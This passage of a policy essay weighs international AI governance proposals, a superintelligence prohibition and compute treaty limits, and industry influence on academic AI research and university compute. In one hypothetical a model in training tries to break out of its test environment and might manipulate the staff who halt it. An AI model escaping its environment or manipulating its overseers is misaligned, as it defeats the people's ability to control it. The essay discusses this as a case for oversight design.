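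The forum's leverage would be access to American models. That leverage is considerable, as foreign customers learned in June when Washington cut off their access to Anthropic's best systems. But it would work poorly on China, which has capable developers of its own. The country that led the forum would also control the reward for obeying it. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and her co-authors accept that the forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise. They want an international agency instead, because they think AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states. Their article appeared during a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the first on AI to bring together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China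 divide*. The UN process is so far a dialogue with no power over any developer.

### How a central project could stop itself

An international project would remove some of the pressure that makes companies weaken their safeguards, but its own managers might still want to continue development despite the risks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed answer to this problem. It describes seven features for a project under the US government, without saying whether such a project would be a good idea. Most of these features would suit an international project too.

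Emergency pauses are the most unusual of them. Suppose a junior engineer notices that Heron, still in training, is trying to break out of its test environment. The engineer tells the staff member on duty, who halts the run at once. That person has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause in writing to the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams took the warning seriously, it would go to the project's board within several more hours, and only the board could decide on a long pause. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause training, which is why longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

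The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before training, after the main phase of training, before the project used the model internally, and whenever the model was to receive new permissions. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority would have to accept it. If the evidence was unclear, the work would stop, whereas a company can usually continue until someone finds a problem.

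American nuclear rules require a reactor's designers to show that a serious meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an advanced AI model, and Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project that applied the rule honestly would probably have to pause.

Staff who disagreed with their managers could take a complaint to a panel of three people outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a colleague argue the case for them. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint, and the project would have its own auditors. The remaining features are limits on AI systems that do AI research, a group to prepare for crises with rival states, and research on ways to verify an international agreement.

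The board would consist of technical experts with legal authority over the project, so university scientists would be natural candidates. They would have a binding vote on training, which none of the bills in Congress would give them. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the American president stop training immediately. An international version with nine founders would need to change this provision and decide whether one leader's order was enough.

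### What CERN and Intelsat can show

CERN shows that governments can share an expensive laboratory for decades and that scientists from rival countries can work in it together. But it does academic science and has no commercial product. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, and each member state has one vote. Governments accept these terms because discoveries like the Higgs boson give no country a decisive military or commercial advantage. An AGI project could not publish everything it learned. Bostrom points out that it would have to keep its models secret from thieves and spies while employing people from all over the world, a problem that rarely arises in particle physics. CERN also did not need to be the only laboratory of its kind, and an American laboratory ran a competing collider until 2011.

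Intelsat's economics are closer to those of AGI. It sold a useful service, paid its members a return, and gave larger investors more votes. The United States dominated it at first but gradually gave up some of its power, which suggests that it could accept a similar arrangement for AGI. Other members tolerated the unequal start because they expected their influence to grow. It is uncertain whether they would do the same for AGI, since the most important decisions might come in the first few years.

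Bostrom also describes how Intelsat failed to become a monopoly. The Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival, Intersputnik, several other countries launched their own satellites, and Intelsat's owners eventually privatised it. A second satellite network did little harm, but a second AGI project would defeat the main purpose of MacAskill's treaty. Intelsat's members argued over how to share a service they all wanted, and never had to agree to switch it off. Neither precedent is evidence that states can jointly stop a valuable system that one of them wants to keep running.

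### The call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists reach a consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) noted the varied backgrounds of the people who signed the call for a ban. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and five Nobel laureates. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The range of signatories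 makes it hard to dismiss the call as the project of one party or profession, though many of them have no expertise in AI.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, also reports an American poll that the institute released with the statement. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but this overstates the result, because people who reject the status quo do not all want the same alternative. The 64% figure is better evidence, though it comes from an organisation with a strong view on the issue.

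The institute's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. By that definition, a system that only matched humans would be AGI-level and would not be prohibited. The statement itself does not define the term or specify who would judge whether a consensus existed or how the public would give its consent. Universities would presumably be very important to the consensus, since one made up mostly of company employees would persuade few people. Hardin quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, it resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's safety cases, applied to the whole world.

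Others want governments to act immediately. Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) argues that they should not wait for another warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has worked out in the most detail how a prohibition could function. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains the institute's draft treaty, which would stop AI progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and the halt could last for decades, though people could keep using existing models.

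The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them reach 10^22 in about two weeks but need roughly four years to reach 10^24. A group that hid a cluster of the permitted size could therefore easily break the monitoring rule but not the ban, which explains why the chip limit is so low.

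Most academic groups have fewer chips than that, so the equipment rule would barely affect them. The draft's limits on research could affect them much more. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification, to stop better algorithms from undoing the limits on compute. A university scientist might need permission to study, or publish, a more efficient way to train a model. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restricted areas narrow, but it is hard to predict which ideas will matter.

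### Replies on verification, racing and power

Critics of any international limit ask how anyone would know whether others were obeying it. Inspectors can look at an aircraft or a uranium plant, but, as SiliconANGLE observes, companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Intelligence agencies could find existing chips through sales records and power use, and inspectors could monitor how they were used. This is a good answer for large training runs but a weaker one for research, which needs only people and a modest number of computers. The chip limits would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

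A halt needs China's participation from the beginning. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. MacAskill's project could start without China, but he accepts that a coalition without it could cause a race or a conflict. A public plan to build superintelligence with ten times the usual resources would give China an obvious reason to hurry.

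The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had started, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A channel for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither country has accepted any limit on training. Before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rely on the two leaders to slow AI down, but not to rule it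 out either, which still seems fair.

The hardest objection to an international project is that it would concentrate power. A monopoly on AGI would remove the competitors who might expose its mistakes, and whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. MacAskill lists this among the project's main disadvantages compared with well-regulated companies. He replies that a coalition is harder to turn into a dictatorship than one country, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. That is plausible, but America's partners would mostly be allies that rely on it for defence, and they might hesitate to use a kill switch against it.

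A prohibition carries a version of the same risk, since somebody would have to track the world's chips and decide what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues admit that this could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course is more dangerous. A government that abused their system would gain control over computers and research, which is serious but less dangerous than the control of a superintelligence it would gain by seizing MacAskill's project at the wrong moment.

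## The case for universities keeping their independence

Almost every plan so far would bring academics into the oversight of AI, whether as board members, licensed testers or experts on an official panel. Some critics think universities would serve the public better from outside. They argue that companies can hire all the scientists they want but cannot buy independent judgement. If academics come to depend on developers for money, data or careers, people will have less reason to believe them when they call a system safe.

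Critics of company ties disagree about how far universities should distance themselves. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) favours "sequestration", which means ending or severely limiting commercial ties. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) rejects a complete barrier, because collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get. A university that refused all collaboration would lose that data and, unless a regulator stepped in, any chance to examine a model before release. Whether independence is worth these losses depends on how much company ties distort academic judgement.

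### Four channels of influence

| Channel | How bias would arise | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | Companies pick applicants whose questions and methods suit them, and applicants adapt their proposals | Funded and unfunded studies of the same question reach different answers |
| Access that can be withdrawn | Researchers avoid work that could cost them the next dataset or model | Critics lose access, or researchers with access avoid questions that others ask |
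| Joint appointments | A second employer sets priorities and may review papers before publication | The same person's work differs between the two jobs |
| Students' job prospects | Students and their supervisors avoid offending likely employers | Criticism rises among students who have secured a job elsewhere |

Company funding can bias a field even when its scientists are honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to favour it and then leaves them alone. Makers of heart-rhythm drugs did this by supporting researchers whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective. The money gave these researchers the means to publish more than others, and many became prominent in their field. They would have reached the same conclusions without the money, so asking them whether they had felt any pressure would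 not have revealed the companies' influence.

### Direct funding and the tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla studied the websites and CVs of 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could determine the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52%) had at some time received a grant or award from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had done so. When they also counted past jobs and company money for doctoral study, the shares rose to 84% overall and 97% among those who had published on ethics.

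These percentages leave out the 118 professors whose funding was unknown. If none of them had received company money, the first figure would fall to 29%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 73%. The broader measure counts one summer internship the same as a large current grant. The study therefore shows that contact with companies was common at four elite departments, but gives little evidence of how much anyone depended on it.

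Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit scientists. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with health researchers. They set up a research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Distinguished scientists advised the council, but company lawyers often chose the projects. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking on health, and some projects looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The companies' motives stayed hidden until litigation exposed their documents in 1998.

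The history shows that an industry can mislead the public by funding good research on the wrong questions, but not that AI companies are doing so. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove intent, that technology companies have probably done more good than harm, and that the harms of AI are harder to trace than a death from smoking. Unlike tobacco companies, AI developers publicly warn about their own product. The more immediate danger may be that they fund work on the risks they find interesting and leave other risks unstudied.

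Anthropic's recent giving is a current example of that concern. In June 2026 the company committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund for studies of AI's effects on jobs and the economy. According to Huamani's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026), it gave few details at the time. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Bak-Coleman, asked what the "funding-starved social sciences" would give up by taking such money. In October the company announced a second, potentially much larger fund, to which it would commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company will wholly own this fund so that it can switch between different forms of giving. Full ownership also lets the company keep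 control of the fund.

### What the publication record shows

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. But citations measure attention, and companies may simply fund researchers who were already successful.

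Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing, the field behind chatbots, had at least one author with a company affiliation. In 2024 the share exceeded a third. They count every such paper as having a conflict of interest, but by their definition a person can have a conflict without acting on it.

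Social media research depends on companies for data, much as AI safety research does. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for recent funding, employment or collaboration that linked the papers' authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie by this measure. About a third of the academic editors also had ties.

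The topics also differed, with company ties unusually common in papers on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on platform dynamics. One would expect this pattern if companies were drawing attention away from their products and towards their customers. But the study does not show whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers who already had those interests, and it did not test whether the papers' findings were biased.

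Its finding on eminence matters more for oversight. Ten per cent of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support, and nearly every author with six or more of these papers had company ties. If AI research is similar, a government that fills a scientific panel with the most eminent experts will mostly appoint people with links to the companies. It would have to consider less eminent experts to find independent members.

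### The terms of one agreement

A company can influence a study without paying the scientists. Before the 2020 American election, Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms affected politics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise the arrangement in their 2025 paper. The arrangement's main terms divided control as follows:

| Subject | What the academics had | What Meta kept |
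|---|---|---|
| Money | No payment from Meta for their work | The power of the purse, since it paid the research costs |
| Team | The leads' freedom to choose colleagues | A restricted pool, since members had to come from an earlier Meta data project |
| Design | The right to propose experiments and register plans in advance | Approval of every experiment |
| Data | Data with identities removed | The raw data, and control of the platform during the study |
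| Publication | The final say on the papers | A check for privacy and legal problems |

The publication clause was strong, and many academics would be glad to have it, but the arrangement had other weaknesses. The project's independent observer called it "independence by permission". While the study was under way, Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content, so the researchers were measuring a platform with less harmful content than usual. The journals' editors and reviewers did not know about these measures when they accepted the first papers.

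Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to the statistics. People who stopped using the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015, which normally counts as significant. Correcting for testing many outcomes at once raised the p-value to 0.076, above the usual threshold. The correction is good practice, but Meta's own researchers had accepted any p-value below 0.1 when they reported that Facebook improved well-being, so the standard of evidence was stricter for harm than for benefit.

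A later deal between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, shows that a company can limit what researchers find just by restricting their access to data. Four laboratories will receive data about teenage users and can publish whatever they find, but they may not ask what content those teenagers saw. They therefore cannot test Meta's internal finding that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, and 3.3% of what other teenagers saw.

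AI developers now give scientists access to their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for one year. In October, the company's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) listed 20 foundations, institutions and research groups in a programme that gives free credits. These offers help scientists use Claude, and most recipients will never have to judge it. But a university whose laboratories rely on the subscriptions could lose them when the year ends, and its AI safety researchers may be aware of that risk.

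### Professors with two employers

Joint appointments make company work a regular part of a professor's job. According to *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), computer scientists used to spend about one day a week consulting. By 2019, many were splitting their time equally between a university and a company, or spending four days at the company and one at the university. Some of these arrangements had no end date.

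Facebook promoted "dual affiliation", in which researchers divide their time between a university and a company. According to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent 80% of his time at Facebook and was also a professor at New York University. Ben Recht of Berkeley and two other computer scientists replied in an essay, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that the arrangement harms students and holds back research. Jitendra Malik, who worked at both Berkeley and Facebook, answered that Facebook's researchers chose their own topics and could publish results that made the company look bad. Oren Etzioni, then head of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, suggested splitting the time evenly.

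Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, studied how working at a university and a company at the same time affects research, and identified 3,965 AI researchers who had done so. Papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations and other papers 38, but most of that gap arose because companies hire strong researchers. When Yue compared papers that the same person wrote with their university and company teams, the company papers still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method. They were also more likely to concern engineering and language processing, and less likely to address problems from medicine, biochemistry or physics.

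This is the best-designed study of the four channels in AI, and its findings partly support each side. Companies' resources seem to help professors do more influential work, and companies' interests seem to change its subject. The study did not measure whether the professors became less critical of their employers. For oversight, the simplest answer is to treat a professor who spends four days a week at a developer as an insider, as the rules for Europe's scientific panel already do.

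### Students who need jobs

Companies recruited nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to Brookings. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A doctoral student who plans to apply to three developers might reasonably hesitate to publish an attack on one of them, and a well-meaning supervisor might suggest another topic.

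There is much less evidence for this channel than for the others. Hiring figures show that students have a motive for caution, but not that they act on it. The motive could be weak, because a student whom several companies want to hire risks little by annoying one. Recruitment may do more damage by removing critics from universities altogether. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, describe colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for what they call the "Silicon Tower", where staff use models months ahead of the public's. Chandar and Frazier fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

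### What medicine has measured

The evidence on bias is better in medicine because researchers disclose the funding of most clinical trials, and many trials address the same question in similar ways. A 2017 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that evaluates medical evidence, combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were about 27% more likely to report that it worked and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

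A smaller study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Some of that gap may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials only when a treatment already looks promising.

Not every review has found a significant link between funding and conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of infant formula trials, found none, although 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials were positive (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 with other declared funding (64%). The difference is in the same direction as in the larger reviews, but 11 trials are far too few to confirm it or rule it out.

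Some bias is likely in AI too, but the medical figures do not show how much. A drug trial has a defined outcome, such as survival, whereas evaluators of an AI model choose what to test and what counts as a failure, which leaves more room for bias. But outsiders can check many claims about a released model in an afternoon, which no doctor can do with a drug trial. Much AI research also resembles basic science, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that the effects of industry money there are less well known.

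### Why a tie is not proof

Scientists with company ties have published findings that embarrassed companies. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, and the academic Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial facial-recognition systems, including Microsoft's, made more errors on women and people with darker skin. The Brookings paper that warned of industry's growing influence over AI research came from an MIT project with grants from Microsoft and IBM. LeCun conceded that Meta had published misleading benchmark results for its Llama 4 model, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

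These cases show that company ties do not always silence people, but they cannot rule out that ties sometimes do, because nobody can count the papers that a company stopped or a scientist decided not to write. LeCun spoke as he was leaving Meta. Gebru moved to Google and left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

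Companies treat funding as a reason for doubt when a rival provides it. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of Google, because Oracle funded the group. That suspicion was fair, and it is just as fair when Google is the funder. It justifies checking a result more carefully, but not rejecting it without reading it.

### Remedies

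Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main association for language-processing research, the ACL, did not require authors to state their conflicts of interest, and suggested adding a checkbox. A checklist that accompanies *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is much broader. It covers funding, free compute or model access, and past jobs, shares and relatives at companies with an interest in language models, whether or not the authors think these affected the work. The paper's completed checklist lists one author's employment at a bank and the grant that paid about $70 for access to models. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026) recommends that researchers share as much as they can, but notes that some funders, particularly military ones, forbid it.

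Disclosure works only if someone checks it. Of the statements that declared "no competing interests", 42% had a hidden tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to audit old papers and to treat a failure to disclose as an ethical breach, with retraction as a possible penalty. Even when a statement is honest, readers have to guess how much to discount the result.

Contracts can prevent some problems that disclosure only reveals. The Meta agreement shows that a right to publish is not enough. A better contract would also let the academics choose the questions, require the company to log every change it makes to the system during the study, and guarantee access for a fixed time after publication. It would give the same data to a second team with no ties to the company, so that they could check the results. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect users' privacy and delay the release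 of dangerous details, but an outside arbitrator could decide when doing so is justified.

Pooled funds separate each grant from a particular donor. But the Council for Tobacco Research was a pooled fund with respected advisers, so pooling gives little protection if the industry's representatives choose the projects. A sound fund would collect money by a fixed formula and let scientists without company ties award it. Nguyen and colleagues would allow no industry money for safety specifications.

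Government or endowment funding gives universities the most independence from companies. But governments have their own interests, especially when they see AI as a contest with a rival state, and a university's endowment may own shares in AI developers. Public funding for models and compute would reduce universities' dependence on companies, but only a law or a contract can give researchers access to a developer's own systems.

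### How to measure the bias

The dispute continues partly because nobody has compared AI evaluations with and without company funding, as Cochrane reviewers did for medical studies. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues for separating the organisations that train models from those that evaluate them, which is a sensible precaution. A matched comparison could show how much this precaution helps.

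Suppose a developer gives many academic teams the same version of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and the same question, such as how often it deceives its users. A lottery decides which teams receive the developer's money and which receive an equal sum from a foundation. Judges who do not know who paid then score each report for the faults it found and how seriously it treated them. All the teams need equal access because, if the developer gave its own grantees better access, they might find more faults than the other teams, which would hide any reluctance to report them.

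Such an experiment would need about 120 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the infant formula trials, where 80% of funded reports and 64% of the others were favourable. This assumes the usual 5% significance level. The experiment could need fewer reports if it compared the number of faults in each one. Researchers could more cheaply collect existing evaluations of the same model and match them by method and access, though the funded teams might still differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded.

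A lottery would also remove industrial selection, because the developer could no longer choose whom to fund. If the two groups agreed, that would indicate that the money does not bias the research, but not whether the usual way of awarding it does. The experiment would therefore need a third group of teams that the developer picks as it normally does.

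## Can universities still contribute at the frontier?

Independent overseers are of little use if they cannot follow the science. Every plan that gives academics a role, from seats on a standards board to Europe's scientific panel, assumes they can still do useful work on the most advanced systems. Universities now build almost no frontier models, but evaluating a model takes different resources from building one, and usually fewer.

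### The compute gap

In December 2024, Klyman and colleagues estimated that companies had more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities and produced models 50 times larger. Cost explains much of the gap. Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first Transformer model in 2017, and almost $200 million on computing for its Gemini Ultra model in 2023.

Governments have since paid for larger academic machines. The most powerful in the United States is Horizon, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds and the Texas Advanced Computing Center runs. It opened to early users in November 2026 with 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, according to *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026). The NSF granted the new centre $457 million over four years. Officials had worried that the Trump administration's planned cuts to the NSF would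 halt the project, according to *University of Texas beefs up supercomputing* (Axios, 2025).

A comparison with a company's data centre needs a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

1. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a data centre in Memphis, 110,000 Blackwell processors count as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.53 each.
2. At that rate, Horizon's 4,000 GPUs are worth about 10,100 H100-equivalents.
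3. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI and which Anthropic also uses, now has about 1,475,000, by Epoch AI's estimate.
4. Dividing 10,100 by 1,475,000 gives 0.7%, or one part in 146.

Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, so the company figure in this comparison is uncertain. Its August profile of Colossus 2 gave 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 110 times Horizon's computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80% of its figures for electrical power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The country's best academic machine therefore has roughly a hundredth of the computing power of one company site, perhaps somewhat less, and the largest developers use several sites.

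Klyman and colleagues report that in 2024 the University of Texas planned to buy 600 H100s while xAI was training Grok on 100,000, a ratio of one to 167. Surprisingly, Texas has roughly kept pace since then, but only with a very large federal grant, and it may not keep pace for long. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the GPUs in Texas's Horizon supercomputer are already all installed. Epoch AI expects one Meta site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would be 366 times Horizon's computing power.

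### What a hundredth can do

The earlier calculation about hidden clusters assumed that each H100-equivalent does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, Horizon does about 5 × 10^18 a second and would need about 230 days to reach 10^26 operations, the amount of training compute that Google suggested as a first definition of a frontier model. Colossus 2 would need less than two days. A group of universities could in principle train a model with that much compute on Horizon, if it had the whole machine for those 230 days and got the training right the first time.

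No single AI project will get all of Horizon, because the machine also has to serve medicine, astronomy, earthquake science and much else. More than 130,000 students and researchers have used the Texas centre's earlier large systems. If 900 research teams shared Horizon equally, each would have between four and five GPUs, within the range of one to eight that was typical for academics in 2024. Companies have more chips and can put most of them to work on one project.

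Evaluating a model takes much less compute than training it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about a terabyte at eight bits per parameter, which fits in the memory of eight Blackwell GPUs. A university can therefore run and test even a very large open-weight model. Finding out why a model behaves as it does takes much more compute, since it can mean training many versions with one thing changed each time. A machine like Horizon helps most with this work.

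### America's shared resource and Europe's plans

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American programme for giving academics computing power, data and models. It began in January 2024 as a pilot planned to last two years, but the National Science Foundation is now making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. One of the programme's goals is to advance research on AI security, trust and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

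In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas centre. The money pays for a web portal, training, user support and coordination. The resources themselves come from government bodies, universities and, by NSF's count, more than 25 private partners. GovExec names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The programme therefore widens access, but it still leaves researchers dependent on companies, which worries critics of company ties. A scientist could well test a developer's model with resources that the developer donated.

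NAIRR, like CAISI, is vulnerable because it has no statute of its own. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish it formally, according to MeriTalk. Until Congress passes such a law, the programme is "permanent" only in the sense that the NSF intends to continue it.

Europe has larger public machines. JUPITER, in Germany, was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, and a second European machine of its class should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Horizon ranked 24th on the same list. The ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, which physics simulations need but AI training mostly does not, so it is only a rough guide to either machine's AI capability. Klyman and colleagues noted in 2024 that Switzerland's national supercomputing centre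 already offered academics more than 10,000 H100s, about as much AI computing as Horizon has now.

The European Union wants to go much further. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. It hopes for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion is committed and that the chips will be American. Even if all the money arrives, it will roughly equal the capital cost of one company site, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimated at $35.8 billion in August. Investors who put up two-thirds of the money will presumably want most of the capacity, so the gigafactories may help European companies more than universities.

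### Where new PhDs go

The evidence on recruitment is more encouraging. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and Stanford HAI found that all of the growth went to academia, reversing the earlier drift into industry.

Stanford HAI's summary also says that industry's share of new AI PhDs stayed flat, which is impossible if academia took all the growth. The underlying figures suggest that the number going into industry stayed flat. Stanford HAI's chart shows that industry took 62.75% of new AI PhDs in 2024 and academia took 31.59%. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a blog post about the findings, puts industry's share in 2022 at 77%. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022, there were 122 in 2024. Industry took 77 of the 100 and about 77 of the 122. Academia took about 39 of the 122, which would be more than twice as many as in 2022 if it gained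 all of the extra 22.

So companies did not hire fewer people, and universities kept the additional ones. This weakens the claim that companies are emptying the universities. But the figures count only first jobs, so they leave out professors who depart in mid-career, and some of the new academics are probably postdoctoral researchers on short contracts who may join a company later. The figures also stop in 2024, before the largest pay offers. A decline in immigration may also hurt American universities, which recruit heavily from abroad. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone.

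The skills of the people who stay matter as much as their number. Klyman and colleagues warn that if universities cannot give students experience of building powerful systems, students will have to join a company to learn how those systems work. A new professor who has never trained a large model can still design a good test of one, but may not recognise the shortcuts that developers take or know which internal records to ask for. Time at a company would fill that gap but make the professor somewhat less independent.

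### Models built in public

A few public-interest bodies still train their own large models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, makes the Olmo series. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters, as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has an estimated 3 trillion. Ai2's researchers achieved this by removing duplicates from the training data and selecting better data, which costs far less than buying more chips.

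Calling Olmo "comparable" to Grok 4 is generous. One of the benchmarks is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Stanford HAI's own chart gives Olmo 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%, so Olmo got about three times as many questions wrong. The other company models in the chart scored between 91% and 96%. Olmo's result is still impressive for a much smaller model, but Grok 4 dates from the summer of 2025, and the leading models have improved greatly since.

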